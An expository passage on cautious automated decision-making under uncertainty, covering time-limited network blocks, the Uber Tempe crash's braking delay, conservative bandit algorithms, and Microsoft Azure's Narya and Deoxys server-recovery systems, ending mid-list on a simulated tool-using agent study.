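When the controller is uncertain, Tolay prefers monitoring, an alert or a narrow slowdown to broad blocking. For a disruptive step on a critical device, the default is to ask an administrator. A device is critical if interrupting it could affect safety, medical care, access to buildings or industrial operations.

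Each slowdown or block has a time limit. The controller lifts the restriction when the time runs out, an administrator overrides it or new evidence removes the suspicion, and then checks that it is gone. The time limit matters most when nobody notices a mistake. With a ten-minute limit, a wrongly blocked camera loses ten minutes of footage instead of staying blocked until somebody complains. However, an attacker can wait for the block to expire.

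Lifting a restriction does not always undo its effects. If the controller blocks a hospital monitor and unblocks it five minutes later, the connection returns, but a nurse may have missed an alarm in between. That is why Tolay's stricter rules for critical devices make sense, even though every step on the list is technically reversible.

Nobody has tested the framework. Tolay describes it as a concept and research agenda, reports no measurements and gives no specific time limits or thresholds. One of the planned tests would compare the system in a laboratory with and without automatic reversal, to measure how much reversal shortens wrongful blocks.

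### When waiting is the dangerous choice

In March 2018 a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report describes a delay in the system called "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the system held back its planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second, but got no alert when it began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

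The car's data show how the time ran out:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly, and the system predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | The system recognizes an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
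| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It did not brake hard even after the delay, because Uber had designed the system to use its maximum braking only if that would prevent a collision. If a crash was unavoidable, the system slowed the car gradually and left any further action to the operator.

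The NTSB writes that briefly suppressing a planned motion, as this delay did, "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system under development will produce false alarms. But it says that such suppression, particularly together with the decision not to brake merely to soften a crash, "limited the layers of safety redundancy and reduced safety". Its formal conclusion about braking concerns that decision, which it found had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

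A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped, but much less than also letting braking increase faster. If the car had started braking when suppression began, within the system's own limits, it would still have hit her at somewhat over 30 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could increase left too little time to reach full strength. With the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The calculation ignores any delay in the brakes and assumes she would have been in the same place.

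Waiting for more evidence is useful only if there is still time to act on it. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in a second. A one-second check may do little harm when a collision is five seconds away, but in Tempe it used up most of the 1.2 seconds left. The permitted delay should therefore depend on how much time remains.

The threshold for acting also depends on the stakes. If a needless emergency stop does one thousandth of the harm that braking for a real pedestrian would prevent, then under the threshold formula the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a real pedestrian is above about 0.1%. Even a high rate of false alarms would then not justify waiting, unless hard braking is more harmful than assumed here, for example because other cars might hit the vehicle from behind.

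Uber gradually removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before, so this is little evidence about false alarms at the original speed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognized the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the actual impact. Most of this improvement came from detecting the danger earlier, since the old system had predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

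### Switching between the system and its default

The changing classifications in Tempe were a problem in themselves. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the system switched several times between classifying the woman as "vehicle" and "other". Although it had been tracking her for seconds, it ignored her earlier positions after each switch and predicted that she would stay still. An evidence floor can fail in the same way if a server alternates between two fault categories and the system counts only the cases in the current one. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's history when the classification changed.

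A single threshold can also make a system switch its response on and off repeatedly. Suppose a network controller slows a camera's traffic when the camera's risk score is above 0.80. If the score alternates between 0.79 and 0.81 every minute, the controller imposes and lifts the restriction 30 times an hour. The restriction can itself cause the alternation, because slowing the traffic lowers the score, which lifts the restriction and lets the suspicious traffic resume.

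One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example starting the restriction above 0.85 and lifting it only below 0.70. Another is to keep each response in place for a minimum time. Both sometimes prolong the restriction after the danger has passed, so the gap between thresholds and the minimum time should be smaller for critical devices. For emergency braking, a minimum wait before the first response would repeat Uber's mistake.

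A default can also go out of date while nobody is using it. Oralytics' stored schedules covered up to 70 days, so a participant who did not open the app could keep receiving prompts from an old schedule. Each recorded service outage in the trial lasted two days and fell between the Sunday policy updates, so the missing schedules would not have contained a newer policy. The stored schedule would have been less suitable if an outage had lasted longer or a participant had not opened the app for weeks. Insulin rates also go out of date if nobody reviews them after the user's weight or routine changes, as do server rules that refer to discontinued hardware. Designers can give a stored setting an expiry date, but they then need another default for when it expires.

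Passing decisions to people fails if they receive more cases than they can review. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts without passing the decision on. With 1,000 cases a day and 95% coverage, people receive 50 cases, which take five hours at six minutes each. If coverage drops to 85%, they receive 150 cases, which take 15 hours. Coverage can drop suddenly if a software update makes many cases unfamiliar on the same day. Tolay also warns that attackers could flood a system with alerts to exhaust administrators' attention. Tolay's framework would merge duplicates, rank alerts by priority and limit their rate, but Tolay acknowledges that this could delay an important alert.

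Demanding too little of a person's attention is also dangerous. The Uber operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. It cited research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

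When a system asks a person for a decision, it needs a default in case no answer comes, since even an attentive person may be busy with another case. In Tolay's framework, a request to an administrator ends when the administrator decides or a time limit passes. If the time runs out, it might be best to block a spare camera but to keep a hospital monitor connected and alert a second person.

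## Gathering the missing evidence safely

If a system blocks an action for lack of data, it collects no new data on that action, so the block can become permanent. With four replacements on record and a minimum of 20, a system that never replaces a server will still have four next year. If it replaces the server in 1% of outages, as SPIBB does when it copies the staff's replacement rate, it will need about 1,600 outages to collect the missing 16 cases.

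Even without a minimum evidence requirement, a system can stop using a good action because the few recorded cases went badly. Suppose replacing a server really takes 8 minutes, but the four recorded cases were unlucky and averaged 16. A system that picks the action with the shortest predicted outage stops replacing servers, so it never records the new cases that would correct the average. The opposite error does get corrected. If replacement really takes 16 minutes but the four cases averaged 8, the system replaces more servers, and the new cases soon raise the average.

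### Actions with no record at all

Four cases give only a poor estimate. If staff have never replaced a database server, even a million records of their other work will not show how long it takes, so any estimate has to rest on an assumption, such as that database servers take as long to replace as other servers.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show how badly learning can go wrong without such an assumption. They study the reweighting method that Thomas and colleagues used, which estimates a new policy's value from records of an old one. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy chooses never-recorded actions 60% of the time, and each of those earns −1, the records contain none of these losses. The method therefore counts them as zero and values the bad policy at −0.1,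 the same as the good one. Even with unlimited data from the same source, it would still value the two policies equally.

They compare three remedies:

- Forbid every action that has no records in the current situation. This is safe, but it rules out the best action even if there are many records of similar actions in similar situations.
- Predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones. The result is then only as good as the prediction.
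- Allow untried actions, but consider only policies that rarely choose them. Sachdeva and colleagues found this particularly effective in their experiments.

None of these adds a single database server to the records. For that, somebody has to try the action.

### Paying for trials out of a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out how a system can try uncertain actions while limiting what the trials cost. A bandit problem (the name comes from slot machines) is one in which a system repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. In general, after every step t the system must satisfy

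total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × (default's average reward)

where α is the allowance, here 10%. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget for trials.

Suppose the default earns 1 per step, the system must earn at least 0.9 per step on average, and a trial might earn nothing. Each default step adds 0.1 to the budget and a worthless trial uses up 0.9, so nine default steps build up enough for one trial. If that trial earns nothing, the system will have earned 9 after ten steps, exactly 90% of what the default would have earned.

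The method repeats four steps:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on each action's average reward.
2. Pick the action with the highest upper bound, which is the one that could turn out best.
3. Work out what the budget would be after taking it, valuing this trial and all earlier trials at their actions' lower bounds.
4. Take the action if that budget is zero or more. Otherwise take the default.

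An untested action starts with a lower bound of zero, so each trial counts as zero even if it went well. As evidence accumulates, the method revalues the earlier trials too. Once the lower bound reaches 0.95, each trial of that action counts as 0.95, so the action meets the required 0.9 on its own.

A simpler method would take the default until the savings could cover the worst possible run of trials, then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case loss from learning, while their method only adds to it. The added loss is roughly inversely proportional to the allowance, so cutting the allowance from 10% to 5% about doubles it. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In a small simulation, the default earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With a 10% allowance, their method eventually did nearly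 as well as one with no limit.

The limit applies to the total, so it does not protect any individual customer. After 900 default steps, the budget would cover 100 worthless trials in a row. The method also assumes that a trial's reward can't fall below zero, but a disruptive action can do damage. If a failed replacement loses as much reward as nine default steps gain, the system needs 99 default steps to keep the total within the limit, and it would have to treat every untested replacement as that harmful. A budget is unsuitable if no total reward could make up for the harm.

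Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to situations that differ from one another. They describe each combination of situation and action by a list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, so a trial on one server also informs decisions about similar servers. The system takes an uncertain action only if the total reward would stay above the limit even under the worst weights that are still plausible. They prove that the system needs the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs.

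In their simulation, the constrained method never broke the limit. The same method without the constraint broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the allowance was small. The simulated rewards followed exactly the weighted sum that the method assumes, so the result is not evidence about servers whose outages follow some other pattern. Kazerouni and colleagues also note that records of the default action help estimate only some of the weights. Thousands of records of waiting may give a precise estimate of the value of waiting but leave the value of restarting unknown.

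### Choosing how often to try each action

Bandit methods change their choices as results arrive, which many companies' systems cannot do quickly. They also rarely try actions that start badly, so their estimates for those actions stay unreliable. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) therefore looks for the best fixed set of probabilities to use while collecting data. It shows that the common practice of following the existing policy 95% of the time and choosing among all actions with equal probability the other 5% can waste part of the allowance.

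In Zhu and Kveton's example, the existing policy takes three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the new policy must get at least 80% as much reward, whatever each action is worth. Each action must keep at least 80% of its old share, because it might be the only one that brings any reward. The minimum shares are therefore 8%, 24% and 48%, which leaves 20% to distribute. Zhu and Kveton give it to the rarest action until its share matches that of the next rarest, then raise both equally, which gives 26%, 26% and 48%. Mixing the existing policy with a uniformly random choice, as far as the 80% requirement allows, gives 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%. Their method therefore collects about a quarter more cases of the rarest action at the same level of safety.

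Replacement is the rarest action for the servers, at 1% of cases. If the company accepts a 5% allowance, the method follows the staff in 95% of outages and replaces the server in a randomly chosen 5%. The next 464 outages would then produce about 23 extra replacements, enough to pass a floor of 20. Spreading the 5% evenly over the three actions would produce only about eight extra replacements.

Choosing at random also removes the confounding that made replacement seem to take 10 minutes when the true average was 20. Random selection includes ordinary faults in proportion to how often they occur, so the average of those 23 cases will be close to 20 minutes if the logs keep them separate from the cases the staff chose themselves.

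The drawback is replacing some servers that the staff would have left alone, and the 5% figure again assumes that no trial has negative value. If past data already limit how good or bad each action can be, Zhu and Kveton's method can use those limits and may then cut an action below its protected share, as long as better actions make up the difference.

### Narya

Microsoft has run this kind of experiment on working servers. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud are about to fail and chooses a response. It can do nothing, stop placing new work on the server, move customers' virtual machines (the simulated computers they rent) elsewhere, reload the operating system underneath them, or shut the server down for diagnosis. Before Narya,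 Azure handled every predicted failure the same way. It stopped placing new work on the server, moved what it could, waited seven days, forced the remaining virtual machines off and sent the server for repair.

In one of its two modes, A/B testing, Narya's decision engine gives each flagged server one of several approved plans with equal probability, counts the interruptions to customers, and adopts a plan once it does significantly better than the others. A server that Narya flags again gets the same plan, because one bad disk could otherwise distort the results of several plans. Narya starts counting when it chooses a plan rather than when the action begins, so that failures during the wait count against that plan.

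The tests took a median of about 30 days to reach a result, and one took 140. The other method, a bandit, shifts servers towards the better plans sooner. It chooses each plan with a probability equal to the current chance that the plan is best. It normally waits 10 to 30 days before counting a result, because some servers fail only after returning to service.

Several safeguards limit the experiments:

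- Engineers write the plans in advance and prohibit some of them for certain faults.
- The bandit needs a minimum number of observations. Until then, Narya uses the A/B testing probabilities.
- Engineers can set a minimum and a maximum probability for each plan. Levy and colleagues got the best results by reserving 10% of cases for exploration when fewer than 100 servers a day were flagged, and 5% when there were more.
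- Rate limits restrict how many servers Narya can treat at once.

Here, when evidence is scarce, the system tries the plans more evenly instead of falling back on one default, so it cannot get stuck. This is reasonable only because engineers have already judged every plan acceptable to try.

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it covers by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old fixed plan. Always using the best plan would have reduced them by 35.4%, so trying worse plans lowered the reduction by about nine percentage points. The estimate is Microsoft's own, but it is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because it uses the original plan's results from the same experiments. The reduction appeared to jump in July, when a firmware update led one rule to flag many healthy servers, which the old plan would have handled badly. Levy and colleagues lowered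 the July figure because engineers would probably have fixed the old plan if they had still been using it.

The 26.2% covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards. The evidence for the safeguards comes from simulations based on one experiment with disk errors. Without them, the bandit settled almost entirely on a single plan in 27% of the simulated runs, and in about a fifth of those runs that plan was the worst one. Microsoft has since built a larger system on top of Narya. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits the larger system with a further reduction in reboots of over 36%, but that system also changed how Azure detects and repairs faults.

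### What other kinds of evidence leave out

Designers can learn a good deal before letting a system experiment on customers or patients:

| Source of evidence | What it can show about the server policy | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Records of human decisions | Real outcomes of the actions staff often took | Outcomes of actions they never took, or the effect of an action apart from their reasons for choosing it |
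| Silent running, in which nobody carries out the recommendations | How often the policy would replace servers, and where it disagrees with staff | How long the outage would have lasted if staff had followed it |
| Simulation | How the policy behaves over thousands of risky trials | Faults and side effects that nobody built into the simulator |
| Staged release to a few servers first | Real outcomes with limited damage | Rare or slow harms, and problems on types of server outside the first stage |

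Records are the easiest of these to gather, and *Deoxys* (2024) describes a later Microsoft system that learned from them. But records can be misleading, as Narya's disk errors show. In past data, 85% of servers with a certain disk error failed within seven days, which seemed to leave time to move at least some of the virtual machines. Levy and colleagues tested this in July 2019 and saw little benefit at first, because the servers failed too quickly or the disks were already too damaged. It took months of testing to establish that the plan reduced interruptions by about 28%, mostly because it stopped placing new work on failing servers.

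For the same error, reloading the operating system had done well in a few tests outside production, but when Narya tried it on 51 production servers, it failed on all of them because they did not meet the conditions for a reload. Silent running would have revealed this only if it had also checked those conditions. A staged release would have revealed it too, but only after a few dozen failed attempts.

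A staged release protects customers only if results arrive before the next stage. If the policy starts on 1% of servers and that share doubles every week, it will be running on 16% after four weeks, before some of Narya's 30-day observation periods would have ended. Each stage also needs enough cases to give a useful confidence bound on harm.

### When evidence expires

A case that was good evidence last year may be misleading now. Levy and colleagues give the example of a processor that slows down. This can mean it is about to fail, so moving customers off the server makes sense. If an update then makes healthy processors slow down to save power, the same signal triggers needless moves that the old cases still support. Similarly, if a hospital opens a kidney unit, its new patients clear many drugs more slowly, so records from earlier patients make some doses look safer than they are for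 the new ones. Changes in workload matter too, because restarting a server does more damage once customers run longer calculations on it.

When conditions change, designers can discard the cases from before the change or give them less weight. Suppose a software update raises the average outage after a restart from 11 minutes to 20, while waiting still takes 14. The system has 60 old restarts and 10 new ones. Counting them all equally gives an average of 12.3 minutes, so the system keeps restarting servers. Giving the old cases half weight raises the average to 13.3, which is still below 14. Discarding them gives the correct average of 20 minutes. It also leaves only 10 cases, so a rule requiring at least 20 would block restarts whatever the average.

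But if the update didn't affect restarts, discarding the old cases would needlessly block a useful action. Discarding therefore makes sense when a known change clearly affects the action, and only the affected cases need to be discarded. Giving old cases less weight makes sense when changes are gradual or unnoticed.

Narya multiplies the weight of each case by 0.99 at every time step to bring it close to zero after three months. A 90-day-old case keeps about 3% of its weight with the six-hour steps that Levy and colleagues used in their simulations, but it would keep 40% with daily steps.

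Giving older evidence less weight can also bring back the permanent block. If staff replace one server a week and the weights shrink by 1% every six hours, the weighted number of replacements levels off at about four, however far back the records go. To keep it at 20, staff would have to replace a server roughly every 30 hours. A system that lets evidence expire therefore has to keep collecting it, even for actions that currently look worse.

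Narya's experiment with storage timeouts shows the value of guaranteeing a minimum of trials. From January 2020, doing nothing seemed slightly better than moving the virtual machines away and later returning the server to service. In late March the second plan became consistently better, and the bandit switched to it. Levy and colleagues never found out what had changed. They estimate that without that minimum, the bandit would have kept doing nothing and missed a saving of 3.7%.

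## A field trial on failed cloud servers at Microsoft

Deoxys is a learned policy that Microsoft tested on failing servers in its Azure cloud between February and June 2023. Unlike Narya, which experiments with responses to predicted failures, Deoxys learned entirely from records of past actions in Azure. It can either restart the server, which leaves customers' virtual machines where they are, or move the virtual machines to another server, which corresponds to replacing the server in the running example.

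According to *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018), Azure's control software used to wait until a server had been unhealthy for ten minutes before acting, a limit that applied everywhere "due to historical reasons". The software then restarted the server or cut its power and turned it back on. It marked the server for human investigation and moved the virtual machines to other servers only if that failed.

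Microsoft later studied whether the ten-minute wait could be shorter. *Sayer* (2021) describes a policy that chooses a wait of one to ten minutes for each unresponsive machine, based on details such as its hardware and the number of recent failures nearby. The paper assumes that a reboot takes ten minutes. If a machine running 20 virtual machines would recover by itself after four minutes, waiting five minutes causes 4 × 20 = 80 minutes of customer downtime, while rebooting after three causes (3 + 10) × 20 = 260 minutes.

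A long wait also shows what shorter waits would have done. If Azure waits ten minutes and the machine recovers after four, Azure can tell from its records that a three-minute limit would have caused a needless reboot. The cautious choice, a long wait, therefore provides the most evidence. Restarting a server doesn't show how long the outage would have lasted if Azure had moved the virtual machines. Deoxys has to estimate that from other servers, and it leaves the length of the wait to future research.

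### Estimating how much downtime moving saves

The training data were 20,218 past events. A plain comparison of the average outages after each action would be confounded, because Azure's old rules did not choose at random. Suppose the records contain 100 hardware faults and 100 software faults:

| Fault | Moved | Average outage | Restarted | Average outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 90 | 20 minutes | 10 | 30 minutes |
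| Software | 10 | 12 minutes | 90 | 8 minutes |

For hardware faults, moving a server leads to an outage 10 minutes shorter than restarting it does. Across all faults, the average outage is longer after a move (19.2 minutes) than after a restart (10.2 minutes), mostly because the old rules moved the servers with the worst faults.

*Deoxys* deals with this by combining two methods, double machine learning and a causal forest. In outline, they work like this:

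1. One model predicts the outage from the server's recorded features, without knowing which action Azure took.
2. Another model predicts from the same features how likely the old rules were to move the virtual machines.
3. For each past event, subtract the predicted outage from the actual one. Then count a move as 1 and a restart as 0, and subtract the predicted probability of a move.
4. The causal forest, a large collection of decision trees, sorts the events into groups in which moving has a similar effect. For a new server, it gives the most weight to past events that often land in the same group.

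With Y for the outage left over in step 3, T for the leftover action and w for an event's weight, the estimated effect of moving is

sum of (w × Y × T) / sum of (w × T²)

For the hardware faults, the predicted outage is 21 minutes and the predicted probability of a move is 0.9. Each of the 90 moves has a leftover outage of −1 minute and a leftover action of 0.1. For each of the ten restarts, these values are +9 minutes and −0.9. With equal weights, the formula gives −90/9 = −10, so moving shortens the outage by 10 minutes. For software faults it gives +4, so moving lengthens the outage by 4 minutes. The forest has to learn from the data that these two kinds of fault need separate estimates.

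The trees also provide an interval for each estimate, because each tree uses a different part of the records and their estimates vary. The interval tends to be wide if few comparable servers received one of the two actions. If the old rules had moved all 100 servers with hardware faults, every leftover action would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. The forest would then have to use less similar servers.

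The old rules are in one way a better source of records than human judgement, because every reading they used was available to a computer and can be added to the model. If the model leaves one out, the estimate can still be confounded, and the interval doesn't account for this.

### The three rules

Deoxys does not simply choose the action with the shorter predicted outage. Three rules can change the choice:

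- **Fallback.** Deoxys returns to the old rules if the estimated difference between the two actions is under 1 unit of downtime and the interval is wider than 15 units.
- **Restart margin.** Deoxys restarts the server if moving is predicted to save less than 1 unit.
- **Repeated failures.** Deoxys moves the virtual machines if the server has failed more than 10 times in 10 days.

The fallback has to come before the restart margin. Whenever the difference is under 1 unit, moving also saves less than 1 unit, so a system that applied the restart margin first would restart all of these servers and never consult the old rules. Some hypothetical cases show how the rules work in that order:

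| Predicted saving from moving | Width of interval | Failures in 10 days | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 4 units | 1 | Move |
| 3 units | 20 units | 1 | Move |
| 0.5 units | 20 units | 1 | Follow the old rules |
| 0.5 units | 6 units | 1 | Restart |
| −4 units | 20 units | 1 | Restart |
| −4 units | 6 units | 12 | Move |

With a predicted saving of 3 units and an interval 20 units wide, the system still acts, because the fallback applies only when both conditions are met. If the interval is symmetric, it runs from −7 to 13, so moving could lengthen the outage by as much as 7 units or shorten it by as much as 13. A rule that required the whole interval to be above zero would have rejected the move. To pass that test with an estimate of 3, a symmetric interval would have to be less than 6 units wide.

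One argument for acting anyway is that moving the server has about a 72% probability of being better, assuming a flat prior and that 20 units is the width of a 95% interval. Another is that falling back on the old rules gives up an expected saving of 3 units if those rules would have restarted the server.

The argument weakens if large differences are rare, as it did for the 1-minute lead of replacing over restarting. If true savings average zero with a standard deviation of 2 units, the same calculation shrinks the estimated saving of 3 units to about 0.4, which is below the 1-unit margin. By this figure, the system should restart the server or follow the old rules. The fallback therefore catches noisy estimates that happen to be close to zero but misses those that happen to be large, and limited data often produce both.

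The two cut-offs also make decisions change abruptly, as a hard evidence floor does. With an interval 20 units wide, a predicted saving of 0.9 leads to the old rules and one of 1.1 leads to a move. More data can also end a fallback without changing the estimate. Narrowing the interval from 20 to 15 units takes about 1.8 times as many comparable cases, and the system would then restart the server even if the predicted saving was still 0.5.

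The rule on repeated failures favors the more disruptive action. The estimate compares the outages from a single event, so it can leave out the later outages customers would face if they stayed on a server that will soon fail again. After 11 failures in ten days, a twelfth is likely enough that moving customers makes sense even if a restart would end the current outage sooner.

### The main trial

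The trial compared 802 events handled by Deoxys with 845 handled by the old rules. With Deoxys, average virtual machine downtime was 53% lower and the interruption rate was 49.5% lower. This is much better evidence than a prediction from old records, because the servers, faults and customers were real. If the two groups of events were otherwise alike, the result also doesn't depend on whether the causal forest removed all the confounding.

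A reduction in downtime this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Outages vary a lot, so suppose their standard deviation was twice their average in both groups. With 802 and 845 independent events, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 38% to 68%. If the standard deviation was five times the average, the interval would run from 16% to 90%, which still excludes zero. These intervals would be too narrow if many events had a common cause, such as a single power failure.

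The reduction in interruptions is harder to explain. The Deoxys group had only 5% fewer events and 11% fewer affected machines than the other group. If the rate counts interruptions over the same amount of machine time in both groups, affected machines must have had about 43% fewer interruptions each, on average. That could happen if moving kept customers from going through repeated failures of the same server. *Deoxys* does not explain the much larger fall in the interruption rate, so the downtime result deserves more confidence.

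Both figures also measure the effect of the whole system. The old rules lacked Deoxys's causal forest, restart margin and rule for repeated failures, and any of these could have produced the improvement. Much of it might also have come simply from moving more virtual machines. According to *Deoxys*, always restarting leads to about twice as much downtime as always moving. If the old rules restarted most servers, moving every virtual machine could have cut downtime by nearly half without any learning. A third group of servers, with every virtual machine moved, would have shown how much the learned estimates added.

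### Can 2.3% of decisions prevent 18% of interruptions?

In a separate test, adding the fallback left downtime about the same and reduced interruptions by 18.1%. Deoxys returned to the old rules in only about 2.3% of requests.

Similar downtime is what one would expect, since the fallback applies only when the predicted difference in downtime is small and in so few cases. The fall in interruptions is surprising. Imagine 1,000 requests that cause 1,000 interruptions when there is no fallback. A reduction of 18.1% removes 181 interruptions, and all of them have to come from 23 requests, because the fallback leaves the other 977 decisions unchanged. How unusual those 23 requests must have been depends on how well the old rules handled them:

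| Effect of the old rules on the 23 requests | Interruptions each would have caused without the fallback, compared with other requests |
|---|---|
| Prevented every interruption | About 9 times as many |
| Reduced interruptions to the level of other requests | About 11 times as many |
| Halved the interruptions | About 24 times as many |

So the result requires the uncertain requests to be far more troublesome than the rest, and the old rules to handle them far better than the learned policy. This is possible, since Deoxys may be most uncertain about unusual servers, some of which may fail repeatedly. If the old rules moved the virtual machines off such a server, one decision could prevent many later interruptions. But those interruptions would have to be short, or downtime would have fallen too.

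But this would require the old rules to be good at preventing interruptions in exactly the cases where the forest's predictions do not clearly favor either action, and the fallback rule does not select cases on that basis. It uses the predicted difference in downtime and the width of the interval, neither of which measures interruptions.

The difference could also be due to chance. *Deoxys* gives no sample size or interval for the fallback test. If the test was as large as the main trial, which had 802 events, 2.3% would be about 18 events, and a few badly affected servers among those could account for much of the difference. The other events could also contribute, because the two groups would have had different servers and so different numbers of interruptions even with identical rules. If each group had 800 events and the standard deviation of interruptions per event was twice the average,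 differences of up to about 20% would be common by chance, and 18.1% is within that range.

A simple check would be to compare the two groups' interruption rates on requests where the fallback conditions were not met. Both groups handled these requests the same way, so the rates should be about equal. If the group with the fallback also had a lower rate on these requests, differences between the servers or chance would explain part of the 18.1%.

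A better test would randomize only the requests that met both conditions, assigning each with equal probability to the old rules or the forest's choice. This would remove the noise from the other 97.7% of requests, but it would be slow. Collecting 200 such cases requires about 8,700 requests, and the main trial recorded 1,647 events in roughly five months. At that pace, the test would take over two years unless Microsoft ran it on a larger share of its servers.

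The 18.1% figure is therefore weak evidence that returning to old rules when a model is unsure reduces harm, and a reason to study the fallback further. The downtime result is easier to accept. It suggests that the fallback did not noticeably slow recovery, but there were so few cases that even a large effect on them would barely change the average.

### The restart margin saves capacity

The restart margin is a version of the general rule of taking the milder action when scores are close. In Deoxys, however, restarting is milder mainly in its use of Microsoft's resources, because unlike moving virtual machines, it needs no spare capacity on healthy servers.

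Restarting is usually worse for customers than moving, as the twofold difference in downtime shows. Each time the margin changes a move into a restart, the system accepts a predicted outage up to 1 unit longer. Suppose moving is predicted to save 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 units on three servers. Restarting all three avoids three moves but adds 1.5 units of predicted downtime, or half a unit per move avoided. That may be worthwhile if spare servers are scarce, since without them Azure could not move anybody after a larger failure. If plenty of servers are idle, customers wait longer for no benefit.

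The margin also limits only the predicted loss, and the actual loss can be much larger. If moving is predicted to save 0.5 units and the interval is 14 units wide, the fallback does not apply and the system restarts the server. A symmetric interval would run from −6.5 to 7.5, so the restart could cause several more units of customer downtime than moving would.

The evidence for the restart margin is an offline simulation of how much capacity it saves. A simulation suits that purpose fairly well, because counting the moves a rule would have avoided requires only the past events and the policy's choices. Neither the simulation nor the main trial, which tested the margin together with everything else, shows that restarting in close cases reduced harm to customers. An operator who copied the margin to protect customers would be relying on an effect that Microsoft did not test separately.

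### Later reports from Azure

*Azure Automated Virtual Machine Recovery* (Baranda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later report, and describes a system that runs across all of Azure. It reports that the system cut average virtual-machine downtime by more than half over the previous 18 months. That is close to the 53% in the Deoxys trial, and the two publications share an author, but the 18-month period began more than a year after the trial ended. The paper doesn't mention Deoxys or a fallback to older rules, and it gives no sample size or uncertainty interval. Better hardware or faster detection could also have reduced downtime over that period, so the figure doesn't confirm the trial's result.

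Their system starts with the least disruptive repair and escalates if necessary. It may restart a single service after a software fault or move the virtual machines after a hardware fault. It can also reset the server while preserving the state of its virtual machines. This kind of reset would change the choice Deoxys faced, because old records of ordinary restarts could make the reset look more harmful than it is.

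Starting with mild repairs takes time if none of them works. Shaw (2025), in *Kernel Dump based Online Repair*, gives the example of a virtual machine that Azure cannot stop or delete. If every repair fails, the system can take up to 26 minutes to decide to move the customer's work. Microsoft's remedy is to capture a snapshot of the core of the server's operating system and analyse it for the cause. The aim is to identify the problem within three minutes, which would save 23 minutes when moving is the only solution. Shaw does not report a trial of this method.

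When the data from similar servers is inconclusive, Deoxys falls back on old rules. Another option is to diagnose the failed server from a snapshot. If the analysis identifies a broken network component, the system no longer has to average over servers with many different faults. But customers stay offline during the analysis, so it is worthwhile only if the result is likely to change the repair.

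Shaw also describes one way Azure handles recurring faults. Moving customers off a server and aggressively repairing it restores service, but the underlying fault may remain and affect the next customers. Azure can instead restrict some of these servers so that they accept no new virtual machines while engineers look for the cause. The Deoxys rule on repeated failures moves current customers off a bad server, and a restriction like this also protects future ones.

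People still investigate the recoveries that go wrong. *AI-Powered Downtime Investigation for Azure VMs* (Baranda, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that examines unusually long outages afterwards. It retrieves the logs, divides the outage into detection, diagnosis and repair, and identifies which phase caused the delay. The investigation takes under five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 by hand, and an engineer makes the final decision. Such detailed records could help explain a result like the 18.1% by showing whether the old rules prevented repeated failures or whether a few unusual outages distorted the comparison.

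Azure's newer system for predicted failures can also try actions that don't appear in past records. Microsoft added contextual bandits to it, which are algorithms that choose actions based on a server's circumstances and keep learning from the results.

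## Results from other tests in software and medicine

The fallback in the Deoxys trial affected so few requests that its effect on interruptions is uncertain. A simulation can test such a rule on thousands of decisions and show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Li (2026) simulated an AI agent that looks up documents, closes support tickets and gives customers discounts. The study, *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

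The agent chooses among eleven tools. Some have low fees but skip checks, so they may close a ticket that lacks a current approval, which counts as an unsafe outcome. The agent earns 1 point minus the tool's fee for completing a task, loses 2 points for an unsafe outcome, and earns zero for doing nothing.

### More caution without more safety

Li compared a learned policy with a conservative version that adds three rules:

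1. It considers a tool only if the records contain at least five cases of that tool in the same kind of situation.
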